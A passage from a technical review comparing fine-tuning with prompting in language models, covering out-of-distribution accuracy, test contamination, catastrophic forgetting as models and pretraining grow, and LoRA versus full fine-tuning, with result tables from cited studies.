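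Fine-tuned models were rarely less robust than prompted models of the same size. For the four smallest models, the two methods were within about three points of each other. At 6.7 and 13 billion weights, fine-tuning was ahead by 11 to 12 points after training on RTE and by 8 to 9 after MNLI. At 30 billion, it was two points behind on RTE and level on MNLI. Comparing models of different sizes would have given a different answer, since the prompted 30-billion model beat the fine-tuned 350-million model by nine points on RTE. A second family of models, Pythia, gave similar results, with fine-tuning ahead by 2 to 8 points at four of five sizes and level at the fifth.

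This undermines the claim that fine-tuning as such is less robust than prompting, but it doesn't show that fine-tuned models are always better. Mosbach and colleagues do conclude that fine-tuning outperforms prompting for their largest model, though the plots that support this use checkpoints chosen by OOD accuracy. The figures above use checkpoints chosen by ID accuracy, and with those checkpoints the advantage at 30 billion parameters disappears.

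The study also doesn't contradict what Utama and colleagues found. Most of the OPT models scored close to 50% on HANS when prompted with MNLI examples, and even the largest did well in only four of ten runs. These models had little robustness for fine-tuning to erode, and the study mainly compares fine-tuning with in-context learning, not with prompting the same model without examples.

When Mosbach and colleagues followed OPT-13B through training, its accuracy on 50 randomly chosen OOD examples had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy on the full OOD test. A firm with no labels from the new source could therefore often avoid the worst checkpoints by labeling 50 tweets from it.

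### A smaller drop and a higher score

The BOSS benchmark of Yuan and colleagues, whose distribution shifts were chosen to be hard, allows the same comparison on five tasks: sentiment analysis, toxic comment detection, natural language inference, named entity recognition and question answering about a passage. The table gives the ID score, then the average over the task's three OOD test sets. The prompts for the last two models included a few solved examples from the training source, while those for T5-3B included none.

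| Task | Small models, fine-tuned | T5-3B, prompted | T5-3B, fine-tuned | LLaMA-7B, prompted | text-davinci-003, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 / 57.5 | 84.6 / 35.2 | 90.6 / 58.7 | 84.3 / 52.3 | 84.6 / 73.7 |
| Toxic comments | 88.6 / 59.6 | 21.0 / 53.6 | 86.3 / 64.8 | 89.7 / 47.8 | 78.2 / 68.3 |
| Inference | 89.4 / 45.5 | 35.4 / 39.0 | 90.6 / 51.9 | 39.8 / 30.3 | 71.2 / 53.2 |
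| Names (F1) | 79.9 / 54.2 | 0 / 0 | 46.8 / 46.6 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 48.6 / 48.5 |
| Questions (F1) | 93.1 / 50.8 | 46.6 / 17.9 | 94.4 / 52.9 | 67.6 / 41.8 | 82.3 / 60.6 |

The drop from in-distribution (ID) to out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy can be a misleading measure of robustness, because it can grow even when OOD accuracy improves. On natural language inference, fine-tuning T5-3B raised its OOD accuracy by 13 points and its ID accuracy by 55. As a result, the fine-tuned model scored 39 points lower on OOD text than on ID text, whereas the prompted model scored slightly higher on OOD text.

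Fine-tuning improved T5-3B on 13 of the 15 OOD sets, and neither exception is convincing evidence that it eroded robustness. On ContractNLI, a set of inference problems about contracts, accuracy fell from 46.3% to 44.6%. T0-3B, another prompted model, also scored exactly 46.3%, so both prompted models probably gave every example the same label. On AdvCivil, a set of comments altered to fool a toxicity classifier, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 60.8%. The prompted model scored only 21.0% on ordinary comments, most of which are harmless, so it probably labeled nearly every comment toxic. T5-3B is too weak without training for this comparison to be strong evidence about robustness.

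Yuan and colleagues recommend fine-tuned models for familiar text and prompted large models for unfamiliar text. Their results for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 series, support this advice, since it had a higher out-of-distribution (OOD) average than the small fine-tuned models on every task except finding names. Their results for LLaMA-7B do not support it, since that model had a lower OOD average than the small fine-tuned models on all five tasks, despite being many times larger.

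The choice of large model therefore matters as much as the decision to prompt it. OpenAI had also fine-tuned text-davinci-003 to follow instructions, so that model's lead is not evidence that a model does better without fine-tuning. Comparisons with the prompted Ministral 8B, and with many of the prompted models in the question-answering study by Awadalla and colleagues, also involve unequal models.

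The solved examples in the prompt seem to do something other than teach the model about the new source. Text-davinci-003 labelled 68.9% of the tweets correctly with examples from Amazon reviews, compared with 65.1% with examples from the tweets' own training set. Examples from the original source were also at least as good for most other tasks, though not for question answering.

### When higher ID accuracy comes with lower OOD accuracy

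Yuan and colleagues found that OOD accuracy usually rises with ID accuracy among fine-tuned models. For some pairs of datasets, it rises slowly at first and then much faster. They suggest that models first learn patterns specific to the training dataset and only later learn the task itself.

The V-shaped trend for inference may have a similar cause. A model of moderate ability can raise its ID accuracy by checking whether two sentences share words, which lowers its accuracy on other distributions, while a stronger model learns not to rely on the overlap. This could explain why Utama and colleagues saw a drop in RoBERTa-large while the larger OPT models did well on HANS. AdvCivil is the only case where the trend was negative throughout, so models that did better on ordinary comments did worse on the altered ones.

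Yuan and colleagues also tried five methods meant to make fine-tuning more robust, including FreeLB and a method for avoiding known biases in the training data. FreeLB helped slightly on more than half of the datasets, but no method beat plain fine-tuning on all the datasets of any task.

### Newer models and other tasks

Whether fine-tuning helps may depend on the type of task. *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2024) reports that training on a classification task tends to improve accuracy on other datasets for the same task, whereas training on a task that requires writing text often worsens results on other datasets. This would fit the small differences in most classification studies and the early experiment in which full fine-tuning did far worse than prefix tuning when GPT-2 described unfamiliar topics.

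Fine-tuning improved essay grading, a form of classification, in *When Rubrics Change* (2026), which studies how well essay scoring transfers between marking schemes. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on some schemes raised its F1 from 0.222 to 0.353, but its accuracy only from 37.2% to 39.9%. The prompted model had given most essays one of a few common grades, and training led it to use the whole scale. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning how often each grade occurs, which helps only if the new scheme has similar proportions.

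Fine-tuning had less favourable results when the task was grading other language models' answers. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested the 70-billion-parameter model Latxa as a grader before fine-tuning and after one, two and three passes over data from another source. Fine-tuning slightly improved its grading of qualities such as conciseness and readability, but worsened its grading of factual accuracy and most other qualities. This is one of the few cases where a large model that could already do the task lost some of that ability on unfamiliar data. The paper recommends prompting a large model when no training data from the target source exist.

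Two other recent comparisons provide limited evidence about erosion because neither tested the fine-tuned models on data from a new source. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) found that a model with four billion weights detected hate speech clearly better after training on a combination of datasets than when prompted, but the test data came from those same datasets. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, compared prompting with fine-tuning on IMDb film reviews, using three models of GPT-2's size. The prompted models scored 49% to 54%, close to chance, and the fine-tuned ones scored 82% to 87%. Their "out-of-distribution" test changed the wording of the prompt, for example from "positive" to "good", but kept the same kind of reviews. The fine-tuned models handled the new wording better.

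### New facts in the prompt or in the weights

A stronger case for prompting comes from experiments with invented facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on documents containing the facts or placed the documents in its prompt. They then asked it questions that required using the facts in a new way.

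In one dataset, the training text named a fictional celebrity and then described them, and the test gave the description and asked which of four names matched it. With the documents in the prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, which was worse than before training, when it did about as well as guessing. The training text also included other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions. Fine-tuning taught the model to produce those names after a description, which fit the training text, and the model always chose them in the test.

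The gap between fine-tuning and in-context learning was smaller on other tests. The researchers built a large system of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, and replaced the real words with nonsense so that pretraining could not help. Here, fine-tuning alone let the model reverse some statements, perhaps because related facts supported the same answer. In-context learning was still better on reversals and on conclusions that combined two facts. When the documents' only fact about a category was which larger category it belonged to, both methods did poorly.

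Lampinen and colleagues removed most of fine-tuning's disadvantage without changing the training method. They had a model read the documents and write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, which they added to the training data. The fine-tuned model then matched or beat in-context learning on most tests. This suggests that fine-tuning had failed because each fact appeared in too few forms in the training text.

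In these tests, the prompted model has the facts in front of it when it answers, while the fine-tuned model has to recall them. A change of source, such as from reviews to tweets, instead tests whether a skill carries over to new text, because the reviews contain no facts about any particular tweet. The main experiments also used only one model, and the nonsense words may have made prompting look worse than it would with ordinary words.

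### Test data that the model has already seen

Contamination, where the pretraining data contains test examples or close copies of them, can distort all these comparisons except those that use invented material. If a prompted model has partly memorized the answers and fine-tuning disrupts that memory, its score falls even though it has lost no general skill. When different models are compared, one model's pretraining data may also contain more of the test data than the other's.

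In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) looked for signs of contamination in the GPT-3 series and several open models. After allowing for difficulty, they found the models did surprisingly better on datasets published before their training data was collected than on later ones. On classification tasks that could not have been in the training data, the prompted models rarely did significantly better than always choosing the most common label. Current models are far more capable, but text-davinci-003 and LLaMA-7B date from the same period as the models tested, so contamination may have raised their scores on BOSS. Yuan and colleagues suggest testing on data published after a model's pretraining.

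*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* compared training on examples with reading examples in the prompt, using artificial languages whose strings of symbols follow a fixed set of grammar rules. It tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion weights. A model passed if it gave valid strings a higher probability than strings that a single edit had made invalid. Fine-tuning was better for most models on the original language. The two methods did about equally well on new languages with one to five of the grammar rules changed, but both did well only when a single rule had changed.

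On MNLI and its challenge data, by contrast, the same researchers found that fine-tuning generalised better, as Mosbach and colleagues had, but they also found signs of contamination. They still recommend in-context learning for unfamiliar languages because it leaves the model's general understanding intact, although the two methods tied in their own measurements. They also did not search widely for the best learning rate, which may have lowered fine-tuning's scores.

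## Does the loss shrink or grow as models and their pretraining grow?

Many of the experiments used models with fewer than a billion weights, while current models are far larger and trained on far more text. The damage from fine-tuning might shrink with size, because a larger model may need smaller changes to its weights to learn a task. But a larger model has more ability to lose, and long pretraining may make its weights more sensitive to change.

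Nearly all the studies that vary model size or pretraining length measure forgetting, not OOD accuracy on the trained task. Some call tests of other abilities "out-of-distribution", such as science questions for a model trained on conversations. Their results apply to sentiment accuracy on tweets only if the same causes affect both forgetting and OOD accuracy.

### Larger image models forgot less

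Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, fine-tuned pretrained image models on five categories of CIFAR-10, then on the other five, and measured how much accuracy they lost on the first five. A Transformer with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5%, and one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%. They also tried several learning rates for the second task and compared the best accuracy each model could reach on it for a given accuracy on the first. Larger models also did better on this comparison with other datasets, including bird species and house numbers.

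Larger models forgot less only if they were pretrained. Networks trained from scratch forgot about equally at every size, and more than pretrained networks with the same initial accuracy. This may be because pretrained models keep the features of different categories further apart, so training on frogs disturbs the features of cats less. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), the features of different categories scored 0.91 in a network trained from scratch and 0.47 in a pretrained network of the same design. Among pretrained models, the overlap fell as size increased.

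One of these experiments comes close to measuring OOD accuracy. The models learned to sort images into broad categories such as "aquatic mammals", training first on dolphins, say, and then on whales. The task and the head stayed the same while the images changed, and larger models kept more of their accuracy on the first set of images. But these models had already trained on labeled dolphins, whereas our sentiment model has never trained on labeled tweets.

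Ramasesh and colleagues also measured how well the models could still do their pretraining task, sorting images into about 26,000 categories. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Model | Weights | Before fine-tuning | After CIFAR-10 | After house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Transformer | 5.7 million | 27.2 | 18.6 | 0.9 |
| Large Transformer | 86.7 million | 47.7 | 43.0 | 30.2 |
| Small ResNet | 14.0 million | 37.9 | 12.3 | 0.0 |
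| Large ResNet | 62.6 million | 44.6 | 20.8 | 0.3 |

The large Transformer kept much more than the small one. But after training on house numbers, the large ResNet (an older type of image network) had lost 44 points and the small one 38. The large ResNet had started higher and ended no worse, since both fell to almost zero.

### Larger language models seemed to forget more

The same problem affects the best-known evidence that forgetting worsens with size. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* trained four BLOOMZ multilingual models, from 1.1 to 7.1 billion weights, on five writing tasks in turn, such as simplifying text and composing headlines. It measured forgetting as the percentage by which scores on other tests fell, averaged over the five stages. On the MMLU exam questions, forgetting rose steadily with size, from 9.5% for the smallest model to 18.4%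 for the largest.

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. The smallest model fell from 27.2% to 23.8% and the largest from 33.1% to 25.6%, so both ended close to chance. The researchers suggest that the smallest model lost less because it had started only two points above chance.

Their reading comprehension test, which also has four options per question, shows how much depends on the measure:

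| | 1.1 billion weights | 7.1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 36.8 | 48.8 |
| Score after training | 27.3 | 33.1 |
| Points lost | 9.5 | 15.7 |
| Share of the score lost | 26% | 32% |
| Share of the lead over guessing lost | 81% | 66% |

The larger model lost more points than the smaller one and a larger share of its score, but a smaller share of its score above chance. It still scored higher after training, which is what matters when choosing between the two.

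Starting scores don't fully explain the losses. In the mT0 family, the model with 1.2 billion weights fell from 45.4 to 40.2 on reasoning tests, while the one with 3.7 billion fell from 48.6 to 38.4, ending below the smaller model. The learning rate may have contributed, since the researchers used the same one for every size and did not check whether it suited the larger models. Losses could also differ widely between models of the same size. LLaMA-7B dropped from 58.7 to 40.4 on the reasoning tests, but Alpaca, a version of it that had already been trained on general instructions, dropped only from 60.1 to 53.7.

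Ramasesh and colleagues also ran a small test on language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion weights. The models trained on film reviews and then on Wikipedia, and the larger ones predicted the next token better across the two sources combined. This is weak evidence that they forgot less, because larger models predict text better anyway.

More recent work has not found a simple rule. *CapTrack* (2026) measured forgetting across many abilities in small, medium and large models. For most abilities, forgetting neither rose nor fell consistently with size, though smaller models lost more of their ability to handle citations. Each size group mixed several model families, so differences between families may have hidden an effect of size. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) uses a model's size and the amount of fine-tuning data to predict its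 loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning, but it needs a separate formula for each subject area.

Theoretical work also suggests the effect of size depends on how training proceeds. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) found that the width of a network's layers strongly affects forgetting. According to *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), whether a larger network forgets less depends on how much its features change in training, and earlier experiments found that longer training removed the benefit of size. Size may therefore protect a model mainly when fine-tuning is short and changes its features little.

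### Longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied the length of pretraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They used published versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, from many points in its pretraining. They fine-tuned these versions on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations for training assistants, and averaged the results of three runs. For each version, they chose the learning rate that gave the best performance on the fine-tuning task.

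Before fine-tuning, versions of the model with more pretraining always did better. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also scored about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it did about as well as a version pretrained on half as many tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. The AlpacaEval result reflects performance on the trained task and the ARC result reflects forgetting, so neither measures out-of-distribution accuracy on the trained task.

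The effect did not appear in OLMo models with 7 billion weights, which were also tested up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may be safe, or they may need more pretraining before the effect appears. OLMo-1B showed it beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per weight. If the ratio of tokens to weights determines when the effect appears, a model with 7 billion weights would reach that point at about 17 trillion tokens. Meta's 2024 model Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion. However, no experiment here tests whether the ratio determines this.

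The later OLMo versions had seen more tokens, but they had also reached a lower learning rate, because all the versions came from a single pretraining run in which the rate gradually fell. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained their own small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run.

They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured how much worse the models became at predicting web text. The more pretraining a model had, the more the noise harmed it. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Beyond some amount of pretraining, the extra damage outweighed the gains from extra pretraining, so the final model was worse than one with less pretraining.

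Tuning the learning rate helped in some cases, because a sensitive model can be trained with a lower learning rate if the task allows it. Even with learning rates chosen for the fine-tuning task, long pretraining eventually made models worse at predicting web text after fine-tuning on four of six tasks, including classifying the sentiment of film reviews. For two tasks, it worsened performance on the fine-tuning task itself. A lower learning rate would have protected the models better, but they would have learned less from fine-tuning.

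### How extra knowledge can add to the damage

Springer and colleagues offer an explanation based on a two-layer linear network. During pretraining, the network learns features one after another, from strongest to weakest. Fine-tuning can change the strength of a learned feature, but a feature with zero strength stays at zero.

Suppose a feature should have strength p for the pretraining text and strength q for the new task. If the network never learned the feature, its squared error on the pretraining text is p². If it learned the feature and fine-tuning then moves the strength to q, the error is (q − p)². With p = 0.3 and q = 0.7, the two errors are 0.09 and 0.16, so the network is worse on pretraining text than if it had never learned the feature. This happens whenever q is more than twice p.

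Springer and colleagues prove that longer pretraining eventually harms such a network if the new task calls for much stronger features than pretraining did. A penalty on changes to the weights delays the harm but makes the network worse at the new task. The result depends on the mismatch between the tasks, since a feature with q = p suffers no damage. The result is also about forgetting, because it concerns error on the pretraining task.

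Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attributed more of the forgetting to the falling learning rate during pretraining. A lower learning rate lets a model settle where the training loss is sharper, meaning that the loss rises faster when the weights change. They estimated sharpness by adding noise to a model's weights and measuring how much its predictions changed. In SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, two open models, sharpness held steady while the pretraining learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. Forgetting after fine-tuning SmolLM3-3B jumped at the same point.

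Rofin, Varre and Flammarion acknowledge that this correlation does not prove cause. It also seems not to be the whole explanation, because in the small models of Springer and colleagues, sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens even though the learning rate had fallen to zero in all of them. But if sharpness is part of the cause, developers could reduce the problem without shortening pretraining, either by keeping the learning rate higher for longer or by using a training method that avoids sharp regions, as *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) does.

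Ramasesh and colleagues found that image models forgot less the longer they were pretrained, in every combination of model and task tested. However, they measured how much the models forgot of an earlier fine-tuning task, whereas Springer and colleagues measured the loss of abilities from pretraining. Longer pretraining could help a model retain fine-tuned tasks and still make it lose more of its pretrained abilities.

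### Does LoRA retain more because it learns less?

If large models lose abilities when fine-tuning changes all their weights, LoRA might prevent the loss. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B, after searching for a good learning rate for each. They trained the model on programming or mathematics, using either billions of tokens of ordinary text or a smaller set of questions and answers. They measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and science.

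The table shows three of the comparisons, with scores in percent and a LoRA rank of 256. The new skill is solving either programming problems or school mathematics problems. The new-skill columns show the best score during training, and the last two columns show the general score at or near the end of training.

| Training data | New skill, full | New skill, LoRA | General score, full | General score, LoRA |
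|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Mathematical web pages | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

In every row, LoRA had the higher general score but learned less. Lower ranks learned and forgot even less. A model that doesn't change forgets nothing, so it is more useful to ask whether LoRA forgets less for the same amount learned. Biderman and colleagues examined this by plotting the new skill against the general score after different lengths of training.

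When the model trained on code, it forgot less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning at every level of programming skill that both methods reached, though LoRA needed more data to get there. When the model trained on programming questions with answers, rank-256 LoRA matched the best score of full fine-tuning (49.8% against 49.7%) and still caused less forgetting.

In mathematics, LoRA forgot less because it learned less. On the mathematical web pages, the two methods forgot about the same amount for a given gain in mathematics, until full fine-tuning became much better at mathematics without forgetting more. On the questions and answers, full fine-tuning had a slightly better balance between learning and forgetting. Training on the web pages caused the least forgetting, perhaps because they contain a lot of ordinary English.

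### New directions in the weights

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, trained RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks with both methods until they were about equally accurate, then measured how well the models still predicted pretraining text. LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning on all six tasks. If accuracy is a good measure of how much a model has learned, LoRA's better retention in these experiments cannot be explained by it learning less.

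They also looked at how the weights had changed. Any weight matrix W is a sum of simple parts:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction v and produces an output in one direction u, with a strength s called the singular value. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the strongest parts. LoRA added strong parts with directions unlike any of the original ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these new directions intruder dimensions. A direction counts as an intruder if its cosine similarity with every original direction is below a chosen threshold. This is possible even though the original directions span the whole space. With 1,024 dimensions, a vector made of equal amounts of all the original directions has a similarity of only 1/32, about 0.03, with each.

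These new directions caused much of the forgetting that LoRA did produce. Scaling them down after training made the models much better at predicting pretraining text and reduced task accuracy very little. This resembles averaging LoRA's weights with the pretrained ones, but it shrinks only the most harmful part of the weight change.

With some learning rates and scaling factors, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning despite nearly identical task accuracy. It forgot least at the settings that produced the fewest intruders. LoRA also tended to forget more when a model learned many tasks in sequence, perhaps because the intruders accumulated. At a rank of 2,048, LoRA training on mathematics produced no intruders in Llama-2-7B and changed its weights in much the same way as full fine-tuning.

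The learning rate has a similar effect on full fine-tuning. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each at a range of learning rates and compared them at the same training loss. Higher rates moved the features further from their pretrained state and lowered scores on general tests. These comparisons matched the models on training loss, so they don't show which learning rate gives the best results on new examples.

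*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) connects forgetting to a model's distance from the original, and uses this to explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. A useful measure of that distance has to reflect how the model's features or predictions have changed. The size of the weight change is not enough, because in the noise experiments of Springer and colleagues, weight changes of equal size did more harm to models with longer pretraining.

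### Size and accuracy on a new source

None of these language-model studies measures OOD accuracy on the trained task across model sizes while holding the task, the shift and the tuning effort fixed. The gap between PEFT and full fine-tuning shrank as models grew for prompt tuning on T5, prefix tuning on GPT-2, and LoRA on RoBERTa with altered text, but the GPT-2 and RoBERTa comparisons each cover only two sizes. Alderete and colleagues trained models of only one size.

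*How Much is Too Much?* (Rathore, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with LoRA ranks from 8 to 128. Most of its tests on other data changed the subject, for example from medical to legal questions, so they measured retention or transfer to another task. The nearest it came to testing OOD accuracy was training the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and testing them on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems. Llama's accuracy fell from 31.2% to 22.3%, while Qwen's rose from 26.0% to 32.7%. The models are similar in size, so size cannot explain the opposite results. The tests also compared LoRA only with the models before fine-tuning, so they cannot show whether full fine-tuning would have done better or worse.

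Some of the improvements may have little to do with knowledge or reasoning. Qwen scored 11.3% on the medical questions before training, well below the 25% it would get by guessing among four options. After training on school mathematics, it scored 26.6%. It is very unlikely to have learned medicine from those problems, so it probably learned to give its answers in a form the scoring program could recognize.

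LoRA did better than full fine-tuning in most cases on data from the same source as the training data. Rank made little difference on general knowledge questions. Llama scored between 57.2% and 57.4% on MMLU at all five LoRA ranks, compared with 53.0% after full fine-tuning. Rank mattered more on mathematics and medicine, and no single rank was always best. Rathore and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, which may have favored one of the methods.

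The most striking loss was on the same kind of problems used for training. Llama solved 81.7% of the GSM8K test problems before fine-tuning. After training on the GSM8K training problems, it solved 65% to 71% with LoRA, depending on the rank, and 56.3% with full fine-tuning. Llama had already been trained extensively to follow instructions, and GSM8K's worked solutions may have taught it a less effective way to reason than the one it already used. A strong model can get worse at the task it is trained on because it has more to lose from such examples than a weak model does.
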